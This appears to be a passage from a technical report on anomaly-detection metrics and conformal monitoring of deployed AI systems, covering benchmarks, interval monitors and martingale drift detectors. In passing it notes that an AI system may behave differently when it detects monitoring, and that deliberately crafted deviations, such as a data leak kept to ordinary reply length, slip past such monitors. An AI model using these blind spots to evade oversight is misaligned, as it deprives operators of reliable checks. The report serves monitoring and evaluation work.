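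The LSTM had the best F1 on all five datasets, and linear regression had the worst. Mathonsi and van Zyl conclude that better forecasts give better intervals, which in turn give faster and more accurate detection. The neural networks broadly led on all of these measures, but the models ranked differently on intervals than on detection. On the electricity, bicycle and bearing data, another neural network, the echo state network, had better interval scores than the LSTM at both the 95% and 99% levels, yet the LSTM was better at finding anomalies.

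F1 also doesn't show how the errors divided between misses and false alarms, which the study did not report separately. In three of the five datasets, the researchers had inserted the anomalies at random. For the bearings, the paper describes the data as labelled in one place and unlabelled in another. The F1 scores therefore mostly measure how well each method finds the disturbances that one random procedure produced.

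### Anomalies that last

All five datasets were time series, meaning measurements in order of time. Operators of AI systems collect these too, such as the average response time in each minute. One anomaly can last for hours. If a fault runs from 2:00 to 5:00 in the morning, 180 consecutive minutes are labelled anomalous. An operator needs only one alarm, preferably early, but scoring each minute separately treats the fault as 180 anomalies, so a single alarm at 2:01 has a recall of 1/180.

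*Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Huet, Navarro and Rossi, 2022) gives an example of how misleading precision and recall can be. One set of alarms came close to every event but had a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.09. Another found only one event, a long one, but had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.91.

From 2018 onwards, many researchers handled long anomalies with point adjustment, which counts every point in an anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any of them. The reasoning, according to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), is that one alert may be enough for a timely reaction. In an example from that paper, the adjustment raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85. In an example from Sørbø and Ruocco, it raises F1 from 0.17 to 0.95, even though one of the detector's two alarms is false.

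But a detector can easily hit a long stretch by accident. Suppose 10,000 minutes of data contain two faults, each lasting 500 minutes, and a detector flags 1% of the minutes at random. It has a 99.3% chance of flagging at least one minute of a given fault, since it would have to miss all 500 to fail. On average it flags 10 anomalous minutes and 90 normal ones. Without adjustment, its precision is 10% and its recall 1%, so F1 is 0.02. If it hits both faults, the adjustment counts all 1,000 anomalous minutes as detected and leaves the 90 false alarms unchanged. Precision becomes 92%, recall 100% and F1 0.96.

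*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed this on real benchmark datasets. On data from a water treatment plant, random scores had an F1 of 0.97 with point adjustment and 0.22 without. Random scores could therefore match or beat published detectors. *Detecting the Undetectable* (July 2026) still reports point-adjusted F1, though it acknowledges the problem and also reports a stricter measure.

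### Do the replacements work?

That stricter measure is a version of PA%K, which credits a whole stretch only if the detector flags at least K% of it. Researchers have proposed several other replacements:

- Range-based F1 gives credit for finding an event and for how much of it the alarms overlap.
- Affiliation F1 uses the distance in time between the alarms and the nearest anomaly, compared with what random alarms would achieve.
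- VUS, short for "volume under the surface", combines results over all alarm thresholds and over a range of tolerances for alarms that are slightly early or late. VUS-ROC starts from the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. VUS-PR starts from the curve of precision against recall.

Most of the evidence that these measures resist random detectors came from the people who proposed them. Lyu tested the measures independently in *Did We Actually Fix It?* (July 2026). The main test used 250 time series with one anomaly each. On every series, Lyu made 41 attempts with detectors that had no information about the anomaly, such as random noise, random walks and regularly spaced spikes. An attempt succeeded if it scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors. The table gives the share of series on which an uninformed detector succeeded, by number of attempts.

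| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

All the replacement metrics worked fairly well when a detector had only one attempt. When it had 41 and only the best counted, a useless detector scored nearly as well as the best real one on almost every series under affiliation F1. That is worse than point adjustment, for which Lyu's figure was about 76%. Machine-learning researchers often run a method from several random starting points, so someone who reports only the best run can inflate a score this way without intending to cheat.

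VUS-ROC and VUS-PR give different results because anomalies are rare. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous point has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. It averages 0.5 for random scores. But all the anomalous points in a series are next to each other, and a random walk changes slowly, so the walk may be high throughout the anomaly by chance. In a typical series, the best of the 41 attempts had an area of 0.90. Precision is harder to raise by chance because only 0.34% of the points in a typical series were anomalous, so nearly all the alarms from a random detector are false. The best attempt typically had a VUS-PR of 0.03, against 0.47 for the best real detector.

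Affiliation F1 is vulnerable because it penalises timing errors only lightly. A single random attempt typically scored 0.68, and a detector whose alarms were off by four times the length of the anomaly still got an almost perfect score. Huet and colleagues, who proposed the measure, had derived its expected values for random predictions and argued that it was robust against adversarial strategies. Lyu's result is about how close the luckiest of many random attempts comes to a real detector, so it doesn't contradict those averages.

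Lyu repeated the test on five more benchmarks, one of which had only a single series. On the other four, the ordering was mostly the same, but the size of the effect varied. On server measurements, where the real detectors were strong, even 41 attempts rarely succeeded. On the Numenta benchmark, a mixed collection that includes New York taxi demand, attempts succeeded on 25% of series even with VUS-PR. Lyu recommends VUS-PR or another precision-based measure, and asks researchers to report how many runs they made.

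In *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) checked 37 measures against nine requirements, such as preferring earlier alarms and fewer repeated ones. None met all nine, so they designed two new measures that do. They left out VUS because it works on scores rather than alarms. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports two practical drawbacks of VUS: computing it for 32 detectors on 870 series took more than seven and a half hours, and it applies the same tolerances to every anomaly, long or short.

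Another limitation of VUS-PR is that it summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Once the company has set its calibrated monitor's alarm level at 1%, it needs to know the miss rate at that level. Sørbø and Ruocco similarly note that measures of this kind are meant to evaluate the detector alone, but in practice the detector and its threshold work together.

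### When the labels are wrong

Every measure so far relies on the labels being correct. Wagner and colleagues state this as their first assumption, but it often fails. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) examined the most popular benchmarks and found four common faults.

One line of code that flags unusually large jumps between neighbouring values could solve 316 of the 367 series in Yahoo's benchmark, or 86%. The constants in that line were chosen separately for each series using the labels, which a working detector could not do. Still, success on a task that one line of code can solve doesn't show that a complicated neural network is needed. The set of real Yahoo traffic that Mathonsi and van Zyl used was harder, but one-line solutions still worked on 44 of its 67 series.

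Some labels were inconsistent. One Yahoo series has two almost identical sudden drops, only one of which is labelled an anomaly. In the New York taxi data, the five labelled anomalies are the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, including Independence Day and large street protests. A detector that flagged only those seven would have a recall of zero, and all its alarms would count as false.

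The other two faults concern how much of the data is anomalous and where the anomalies fall. In some NASA series, more than half of the test data is one long anomaly. In the Yahoo and NASA data, anomalies tend to come near the end of a series, often because the recording stops when the machine breaks, so a detector that always flags the last point would do well.

Label errors can make a measured miss rate too high or too low. Suppose five of the company's 50 "anomalies" are really normal replies. A monitor that flags the 45 real ones and correctly ignores the other five appears to miss 10%. If the labellers instead miss anomalies that the monitor also misses, those misses aren't counted, and the measured rate is too low.

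Wu and Keogh responded with a new archive of series that each contain exactly one anomaly, some natural and some artificial. Lyu's 250 series come from this archive. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Liu and Paparrizos (2024) object that real data usually contain several anomalies, and that marking only the most prominent one creates new labelling errors. Their benchmark, TSB-AD, has 1,070 series from 40 datasets. Four people inspected the data for faults, using anomaly detectors to help judge whether the labels made sense.

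On TSB-AD, simple methods often beat elaborate ones. The best method for single-variable series was a version of principal component analysis, a statistical technique more than a century old. Liu and Paparrizos also compared random scores with 32 detectors under point-adjusted F1. The random scores ranked 26th, so several detectors did worse than chance. *LEAP* (Moya-Mota, Aguilera-Martos and colleagues, 2026) has since reported an average VUS-PR, for which a perfect score is 1, of 0.62 on single-variable series and 0.52 on series with several variables. The best result in the original benchmark for series with several variables was 0.31.

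Even a carefully checked benchmark can make detection look easier than it is. To add more single-variable series, Liu and Paparrizos ran several detectors on individual channels of larger datasets and kept the channels on which at least one detector did well. This removes channels with meaningless labels, but it can also remove real anomalies that no current method finds. Anomalies are also more common in the benchmark, making up about 5% of the points in the multivariate test series, 250 times the share in the company's traffic. If a detector had a 1% false positive rate and 80% recall, 81% of its alarms would be real at the benchmark's base rate, compared with 1.6% at the company's.

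### Which anomalies the miss rate describes

Even with perfect labels and plenty of examples, a false negative rate is an average over the anomalies in the test set. Suppose the company's 50 anomalies are 40 runaway replies and 10 leaks of personal data, and its length monitor catches every runaway reply and none of the leaks. The false negative rate is 20%. With 10 runaway replies and 40 leaks, the same monitor would have a rate of 80%. The company would learn much more from separate rates for runaway replies (0%) and leaks (100%), although the rate for leaks would be uncertain with only 10 examples.

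The mix of anomalies in a test set depends on how people collected them. If the company collects its examples by investigating the length monitor's alarms, the set will contain only anomalies that the monitor can catch, and the measured miss rate will be zero. Customer complaints would add leaks that customers noticed, and random injection, as in Mathonsi and van Zyl's study, would add whatever the injection program produces. None of these sources is likely to include a crafted deviation, such as a leak deliberately kept to the predicted length, so a 20% miss rate on the 50 labelled replies doesn't estimate how often such a leak would get through.

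## How are single inputs and outputs of an AI system checked?

An operator can monitor an AI system at four points: the incoming request, the numbers the model computes while processing it (its internal representations), the output, and any action that follows, such as a refund or the movement of a robot arm. Not every operator has access to all four. The customer-service company can log each request and reply, but if it rents its language model from a developer, it usually can't record the internal representations.

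Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, surveyed current practice for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops, which brought together about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six categories:

- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
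- Operations: is the service consistent across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: are the outputs good, and is the system transparent to people?
- Security: is the system safe from attacks and misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

Prediction intervals are most useful for monitoring functionality, operations and security. An interval for reply length tests functionality, and one for response time tests operations. For security, a request unlike normal ones may be a sign of an attack.

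Workshop participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and conformal calibration can supply them. It helps less with two other problems in the survey. Operators struggle to detect drift (gradual changes in a system's data or performance), and a threshold calibrated on old traffic can become outdated along with the model. Operators also often lack ground truth, the correct answers to compare outputs with, because it arrives late, costs too much or doesn't exist. Without it, they can't measure how many anomalies the monitor misses.

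For security, Rao and colleagues identify deceptive behaviour as the specific barrier, since an AI system might act differently when it detects that it is being monitored. One participant raised the more basic difficulty that it is often unclear what an operator should do once a monitor has found an anomaly.

### Scoring a camera image

Much of the early work on conformal input checks concerned vehicles. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a monitor for automatic emergency braking in a driving simulator. One neural network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and another decides how hard to brake. The distance network was trained only on images with little or no rain. In one test run with heavier rain, the network's error reached almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

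The monitor checks the images before anyone knows whether the distance estimates are right:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, on the 8,160 images used to train the distance network.
2. Run it on another 2,040 images from the same conditions. The rebuilding errors are the calibration scores.
3. Rebuild each new camera image in several slightly different versions, and calculate a p-value from the error of each version.
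4. Combine the p-values into a running total that grows when many of them are small, and raise an alarm when it passes a limit.

A faster alternative uses a network trained to map every normal image to a point near a fixed centre. An image's score is the squared distance of its point from that centre, and the monitor combines the p-values of the last few images.

Images counted as normal if their rain setting was at most 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. The rain stayed within that range in 108 test runs and exceeded it in 92. Each of the twelve configurations of the two monitors raised between zero and two false alarms in the 108 normal runs and missed none of the other 92. The average delay between the rain passing 20 and the alarm was 0.6 to 1.0 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres in one second.

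These results are good, but they come from a fairly small number of runs. Even with no misses in 92 runs, the true miss rate could be as high as 3%. Conformal calibration does not guarantee the false alarm rate here either. The rebuilt versions all come from one image, so their p-values are not independent, and Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge a similar problem with consecutive images. They also chose the final limit by searching for settings that kept the average delay below 25 frames, rather than by setting α.

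In one normal run, the p-values fell when the car passed an ordinary speed-limit sign, which the autoencoder could not rebuild accurately. The monitor also has to keep up with the simulator, which supplied an image every 50 milliseconds. Rebuilding ten versions took about 37 milliseconds, but rebuilding twenty took 75, which is too slow for real-time use. The distance-based monitor took about 2 milliseconds.

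Rain is fairly easy to detect because it changes the whole picture. In *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2022) also tested less obvious changes on the same braking system, using an autoencoder that takes in the distance estimate as well as the image. The monitor detected all 50 runs with heavy rain and all 50 in which the car ahead was twice the normal size. They then removed all images taken at distances of 15 to 45 metres from the training data and tested the monitor on runs that included those distances. It missed 11 to 13 of the 50 runs, probably because a car at 30 metres looks much like a car at 14 or 46.

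Giving more weight to the pixels that most influenced the distance estimate cut the misses to two or three. In the rain test, however, it raised false alarms from zero to three or four in 50 normal runs.

### A score from rotated pictures

Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022) used a different score in *iDECODe*. They trained a network on normal pictures to identify how each one had been rotated, scaled or skewed, which is easier for familiar subjects. A network that has learned what upright horses look like can detect when a horse is upside down, but that doesn't help it with an unfamiliar pattern.

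To check an image, the monitor transforms it at random and measures how wrong the network's answer is. It does this five times and uses the sum of the errors as the nonconformity score in ordinary conformal prediction. The calibration images get their own random transformations, so their scores remain exchangeable with those of new normal images. The limit on false alarms therefore applies to each individual image, without pooling.

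The normal pictures came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Pictures from other collections served as anomalies, so the labels recorded only which collection each picture came from. The table shows the share of anomalies caught when 10% of normal pictures raised a false alarm.

| Source of the anomalies | One transformation | Five | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
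| House numbers (SVHN) | 84.1% | 93.8% | 97.1% |
| Rooms and buildings (LSUN) | 55.7% | 64.2% | 67.5% |
| Many kinds of objects (ImageNet) | 60.7% | 70.3% | 73.7% |
| 100 other categories (CIFAR-100) | 43.8% | 48.7% | 51.2% |
| Places (Places365) | 88.6% | 99.97% | 100.0% |

More transformations helped in every case, but the source of the anomalies mattered more. The monitor missed about half of the pictures from CIFAR-100, which has the same format as CIFAR-10 and similar subjects, even at this generous alarm level.

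Sound recordings were harder still. With twenty transformations, the area under the ROC curve averaged 0.60, little better than chance. Each group of sounds had only 75 calibration recordings, too few to raise any alarm at α = 1%.

### The same check on a written request

The customer-service company could use the same procedure for text. A language model can convert each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for requests with similar meanings. The nonconformity score could be the average distance from a new request to the ten most similar requests in the training data. Calibration would work as it did for reply lengths.

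Distance only measures whether a text is unusual, whereas the toxicity score described earlier measures a kind of harm. A page of computer code would probably raise an alarm because it is far from every normal request, but a polite request to change the delivery address on someone else's account would not.

### Unusual inputs and unsafe outcomes

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) argues that detecting unusual inputs and predicting danger are separate tasks. It demonstrates this with a standard exercise in which a neural network balances a pole on a moving cart. The run is safe while the pole leans less than 12 degrees and the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre.

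Researchers trained a network to keep a pole upright, then changed the strength of gravity and the length and mass of the pole. Many of these changes produced movements that would have been very unlikely in training, yet the network often kept the pole upright. It performed well on average with different masses, but worse under stronger gravity and with some pole lengths. An alarm for unusual movements would have sounded in many runs where the pole stayed upright.

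In an earlier experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos tested their monitor on a simulated self-driving car, with black lines painted on the road to steer it off course. The lines were not designed to evade the monitor. It raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. Every alarm was correct if the aim was to detect the lines, but 36 were false if the aim was to predict crashes.

A normal input can also lead to an abnormal output, as when the assistant answers a routine question about returning shoes by leaking another customer's address.

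### Predicting a safety margin

Lin and colleagues therefore monitor the predicted outcome. One of their tests uses a simulated small racing car that a neural network steers along corridors, using 21 laser beams that measure the distance to the walls. The monitor works as follows:

1. From the car's position, speed and heading over the last five time steps, predict the next five.
2. Find the shortest predicted distance to a wall and subtract 0.3 metres, the required clearance. The result is the predicted safety margin.
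3. Subtract an allowance for prediction error, which gives the lower limit of the interval. The interval has no upper limit, because extra clearance is not a problem.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower limit is below zero.

Suppose the shortest predicted distance is 0.5 metres, so the predicted margin is 0.2 metres. If the allowance is 0.25 metres, the lower limit is −0.05 metres and the alarm goes off.

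The allowance comes from the prediction errors in recent driving. Five steps after each prediction, the monitor can calculate what the margin really was, so it doesn't have the problem of missing ground truth. A rule called adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, then adjusts the alarm level:

new level = old level + γ × (α − e)

Here e is 1 if the true margin was below the lower limit and 0 otherwise, α is the target failure rate, 10%, and γ is 0.005. Each failure lowers the working level by 0.45 percentage points, which tends to increase the allowance, and each success raises it by 0.05 points. Nine successes cancel one failure, so the failure rate settles at 10% over time, even if conditions change.

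The average failure rate over T steps is guaranteed to be at most 10% + 21/T, so the limit approaches the 10% target slowly. For a run of 200 steps, the longest in this test, the limit is 20.5%. It takes 2,100 steps for the limit to come within one percentage point of the target.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of dangerous moments that the monitor misses. Suppose the car comes too close to a wall in 5% of all steps. The lower limit could be wrong in all of those steps while the overall failure rate stayed below 10%. In the experiments, when five of the 21 laser beams were missing, the adaptive intervals contained the true margin about as often as guaranteed, but the monitor predicted only 56% of the safety violations.

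Lin and colleagues improved on this by saving the stretches of driving with the largest prediction errors, training additional predictors on them, and having the monitor choose the predictor that best fitted the current situation. The table compares an ordinary conformal allowance, fixed in advance, with the adaptive allowance before and after this retraining. The last row is from a second simulation, with a larger car on a racetrack.

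| Change in conditions | Recall, fixed | Recall, adaptive | Recall, adaptive and retrained | Precision, fixed | Precision, adaptive | Precision, adaptive and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser beams missing | 56% | 56% | 94% | 85% | 92% | 76% |
| Strong noise in the laser readings | 90% | 96% | 98% | 79% | 61% | 79% |
| Up to five other cars instead of one | 90% | 97% | 98% | 67% | 54% | 59% |

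After retraining, the alarm came on average almost five steps before the violation, out of a maximum of five. Between 21% and 41% of alarms were still false. The high recall after retraining was measured under conditions that the predictors had already learned from, so the results before retraining are a better guide to performance when a change is new.

The simulator supplied the labels by recording when a car came too close to an obstacle. It also gave the monitor the exact positions of the car and every obstacle, which real sensors would only estimate.

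### Calibrating on dangerous flights

In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) calibrated on anomalies instead of normal examples. They designed a warning for test pilots, who fly aircraft whose exact handling is still uncertain. They simulated flights with different handling until 50 had become unsafe. They counted a flight as unsafe if its sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, half the acceleration due to gravity.

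The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. It then checks whether that state is closer to those that preceded danger in the 50 unsafe flights or to states from safe flights. The calibration scores come from the unsafe flights, so the method limits the share of dangerous flights that get no timely warning. With 50 examples, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%, averaged over possible calibration sets.

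On 500 further simulated flights, the measured miss rate stayed within the chosen limits. The guarantee applies to a real aircraft only if its handling can be treated as another random draw from the range in the simulator. A quarter of a second is about how long a person needs for a simple reaction, so the pilot would have little time to abort the manoeuvre.

### A failure limit that changes during a robot's task

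No simple formula can tell whether a robot is about to fail at a task such as putting a carrot in a bowl. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to recognize such failures in robots that run on vision-language-action models, which produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. One of these models, OpenVLA, generates movements token by token, much as a language model generates text.

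The monitor is a small neural network that uses the model's internal representations to calculate a failure score between 0 and 1 throughout the task. Its training labels recorded only whether each whole run succeeded. Training pushed the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. It also pushed the scores after the sharpest rise in a failed run above the scores before that rise.

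A run contains many moments, and each is a chance for a false alarm. If a run had 100 moments, each with an independent 1% chance, 63% of successful runs would set off the alarm. The calibration therefore treats a whole run as one observation:

1. Set aside some successful runs. Use 30% of them to calculate the average score at each moment and how far scores usually stray from it.
2. For each of the other runs, find the moment when the score was furthest above average, relative to the usual spread at that moment. Keep that one number.
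3. Sort these numbers and choose the value h that a share α of them exceed.
4. Set the limit for each moment at the average plus h times the spread. The alarm goes off when a score first reaches its limit.

The band is wide at moments when successful runs vary a lot and narrow when they are alike. If new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, at most a share α of successful runs should set off an alarm at any point. For new kinds of task, Park and colleagues had to calibrate on familiar ones, so the guarantee is only approximate there.

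They averaged their results over alarm levels of 15%, 20% and 25%, much higher than the 1% in the customer-service example. A level of 1% was impossible for familiar tasks in simulation, because only 35 runs were available for calibration and the failed ones could not be used. At most 24 runs could be used to choose h, and with 24 the conformal formula needs an α of at least 4% to give a finite limit.

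The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed runs the monitor caught and the share of successful runs it did not flag. Random guessing gives 50%. In simulation, the monitor scored 85% to 89% on familiar tasks and 71% to 89% on new ones. On a real robot arm, it scored 91% to 97%.

A balanced accuracy of 85% could mean 10% misses and 20% false alarms, or 25% misses and 5% false alarms. Both rates can be roughly estimated for one of the models, π0, because the study also reports accuracy weighted by how common success and failure were. About 84% of π0's runs succeeded. If the proportion was similar in the test on familiar tasks, the two accuracy measures imply false alarms in roughly 5% to 6% of successful runs and misses in 17% to 18% of failed ones.

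For π0, balanced accuracy on familiar tasks was 89% with the time-varying limit and 73% with a single conformal limit for the whole run. For OpenVLA, the two were equally good.

Simpler scores did much worse than the trained monitor. Park and colleagues tried using the probabilities that OpenVLA gave to its own tokens, expecting the model to be less certain when it was about to fail. Balanced accuracy was between 49% and 53%, no better than guessing. A score based on distance from earlier successes and failures reached 67% on familiar tasks but only 51% on new ones. This fits Lin and colleagues' argument, because a new task is unusual whether or not the robot succeeds at it. A separate vision-language model that watched the video scored 71% and took 2.3 seconds per step, while the trained monitor scored 84% in the same comparison and took a thousandth of a second.

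To measure delay, Park and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mark on the video when each failure began. Four researchers checked a sample of its answers and agreed with 91% of them. In failed runs that the monitor caught, the alarm came, on average, 2% to 8% of the run's length before the marked moment. Some of these early alarms may have been lucky, because any alarm during a failed run counted as a detection, even if the robot had done nothing wrong yet.

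All the failures on the real arm were the robot's own mistakes, such as a poor grip. The researchers did not disturb the robot or try to fool the monitor.

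## How are changes in a whole stream of AI traffic detected?

An interval with a 1% false alarm rate works well for a single reply, but over many replies a false alarm is almost certain. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm across 1,000 normal replies is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%. To bring that chance down to 1%, the customer-service company would need a false alarm rate of about 0.001% per reply, and roughly 100,000 calibration examples before its monitor could raise any alarm.

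Checking each reply against its own interval can also miss a change that affects every reply a little. Suppose a software update makes the length of replies harder to predict, so their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 instead of between 0 and 1. The share of replies outside their intervals rises only from 1% to 1.7%. Each alarm looks like a usual false alarm, although the replies together are strong evidence of a change.

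Factories have had to detect changes in a stream of measurements for a century, and their standard tool is the control chart, which plots a measurement over time and marks limits three standard deviations from the average. If the data follow a bell curve, 0.27% of normal measurements fall outside these limits. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (Burger, 2025) replaces them with conformal limits, which don't require a bell curve. But the chart still treats each measurement separately, so at the same 0.27% false alarm rate, a normal process sets off a false alarm about once every 370 measurements.

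### Adding up evidence by betting

A conformal test martingale combines the evidence from many observations into one number. Imagine a tester who starts with a capital of 1 and bets, before each reply, that its p-value will be small. One such bet multiplies the capital by

1 − (p − 0.5).

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 1.49, a p-value of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. While the traffic remains exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. The capital is then a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. If the capital becomes large, the traffic has probably changed.

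Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, limits how often this happens by luck:

P(the capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

To see why, suppose the tester stops betting once the capital reaches c. The bets are fair, so the expected capital is still 1. If the chance of reaching c were above 1/c, those cases alone would push the expected capital above 1. With a threshold of 100, the chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however many replies it checks.

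If every p-value is 0.01, the capital is 80 after 11 replies and 120 after 12, so the twelfth reply triggers the alarm. After the software update in the earlier example, the capital would typically grow by 19% per reply and pass 100 after about 27 replies.

This bet multiplies the capital by at most 1.5, so it needs at least 12 replies to set off the alarm. A single reply could not do so, even if it leaked the whole customer database. Hennhöfer and colleagues therefore recommend martingales as a complement to checks on single observations. Their software includes a riskier bet with the multiplier κp^(κ − 1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1. With κ at 0.3, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 7.5, and three in a row are enough to pass 100. But an unremarkable p-value of 0.5 cuts the capital by about half.

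A change can also make p-values unusually large, for example if the assistant starts giving everyone the same canned answer and its length becomes easy to predict. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) therefore divides the capital into three parts. One bets on small p-values, one bets on large ones and one doesn't bet. At every step, each part gives up 1% of its capital, and the three share the total equally. If every p-value is 0.01, the combined capital passes 100 at the fifteenth reply instead of the twelfth.

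Ville's inequality requires the bets to stay fair after any sequence of earlier results. Vovk and colleagues ensure this by comparing each new observation with all the earlier ones and breaking ties at random, which makes the p-values independent. Using one fixed calibration set is simpler, but an unlucky set biases every later bet in the tester's favour. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, measured this effect with a similar bet, which raised an alarm on about 18% of normal streams despite a nominal false alarm limit of 5%.

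As with single intervals, the guarantee covers only false alarms. *Testing randomness* (2019) points out that how much the capital grows after a real change depends on the quality of the underlying machine-learning model. A martingale built on reply length will never detect leaks in replies of ordinary length, however many there are.

### When the change comes late

In normal traffic, the average capital stays at 1 because a few very lucky runs keep it up, but the typical capital shrinks. For example, a p-value of 0.1 followed by one of 0.9 multiplies the capital by 1.4 and then by 0.6, which leaves 84% of it. With the simple bet, the typical loss is about 4.4% per reply, so the capital is around 0.01 after 100 normal replies. It would then take 23 p-values of 0.01 to raise the capital to 100. After 1,000 normal replies, it would take about 125.

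Vovk and colleagues avoid this with two older procedures. CUSUM divides the current capital by its lowest earlier value, as if the tester had restarted with a capital of 1 at the best possible moment. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the ratios of the current capital to every earlier value. Both give a weaker guarantee, because a false alarm will come eventually, though the average time until it comes is at least c observations. At 100,000 replies a day, the company could set c at one million and expect at least ten days between false alarms on average. CUSUM would then raise an alarm after about 35 p-values of 0.01 in a row, no matter how long the assistant had been working normally.

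The test case was a model that predicts the quality of white wines from chemical measurements. It received data on 1,000 white wines and then on red wines. The alarm thresholds were 100 for the plain martingale, 10,000 for CUSUM and one million for Shiryaev–Roberts. The table shows the median number of red wines before the alarm, for a random forest (a predictor that averages many decision trees) and for a score that ignores the predictor.

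| Score | Plain martingale | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, with its sign | 70 | 68 | 64 |
| Size of the error, without its sign | 222 | 221 | 203 |
| Distance to the most similar training wine | 29 | 29 | 27 |

The choice of score affected the detection delay far more than the choice of procedure did. Dropping the sign of the error tripled the delay, presumably because the model's errors on red wine were mostly in one direction. The distance score was fastest, but it measures only whether the wines are unfamiliar, so it would raise an alarm even if the predictions were still good.

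Some of the martingales stopped growing after several hundred red wines. Each p-value compares a new wine with all the earlier ones, so red wines gradually became part of what counted as normal. An operator who missed the early alarm would have found less and less evidence of a change that was still there.

### Ignoring harmless changes

Traffic changes all the time, and an ordinary conformal martingale raises an alarm whether or not the change matters. If the hospital in the sepsis example starts treating more young adults, its patients are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. But the training data included many young adults, and their risk is easier to predict. Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to adapt to changes like this and raise an alarm only for harmful ones.

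WATCH runs two martingales. The first uses only the inputs, scoring each by its distance from earlier inputs. The second, the main martingale, uses the prediction errors and determines whether an alarm is raised. When the input martingale passes a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to tell recent inputs from old ones, then gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble recent inputs. If only the mix of inputs has changed and the weights are accurate, the weighted p-values are again uniform, and the main martingale is not expected to grow. It grows if the weights cannot account for the errors.

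The two martingales together indicate the cause:

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Grows | Stays low | A mild change in the mix of inputs |
| Grows | Raises an alarm | Inputs too different from the old ones for weighting to work |
| Stays low | Raises an alarm | The same inputs now have different correct answers |

A new microbe that is especially severe in children would belong in the last row, because the same kinds of patients arrive but their risk is different.

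In a test with US survey data on medical spending, Prinster and colleagues shifted the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 observations. The shift was harmless, and the ordinary intervals covered more of the observations than before. The standard martingale still raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. In another test, with small photographs, they increased the brightness distortion in steps. The standard martingale raised an alarm at the mildest level, while WATCH raised one only at the most severe level.

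On three datasets, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect that the correct answers had changed. An earlier method by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which directly tests whether intervals fail too often, took 537, 603 and 803. Both methods were limited to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Under a weaker guarantee, which only controls the average time between false alarms, the difference was much smaller, and the earlier method was slightly faster on one dataset. The standard martingale was as fast as WATCH throughout, so the benefit of the weights is fewer needless alarms.

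The false alarm guarantee assumes that the shift in inputs doesn't depend on the order of past observations. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in a correction, after finding a counterexample with only three observations. WATCH also needs the true answer for each observation. The customer-service company knows the length of a reply at once, but a hospital may wait days to learn whether a patient had sepsis.

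### Watching the scores of safety classifiers

Many AI companies screen requests with a safety classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a text is harmful. The companies rarely learn quickly whether its answers were right. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) therefore tested a monitor that needs only the classifier's scores. The monitor compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. For any possible score, some share of each set falls at or below it, and the KS statistic is the largest difference between the two shares.

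Leong set the threshold by running the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recording the highest KS value in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those values. This accounts for the many chances of a false alarm within one stream, but only for streams about as long as these 50.

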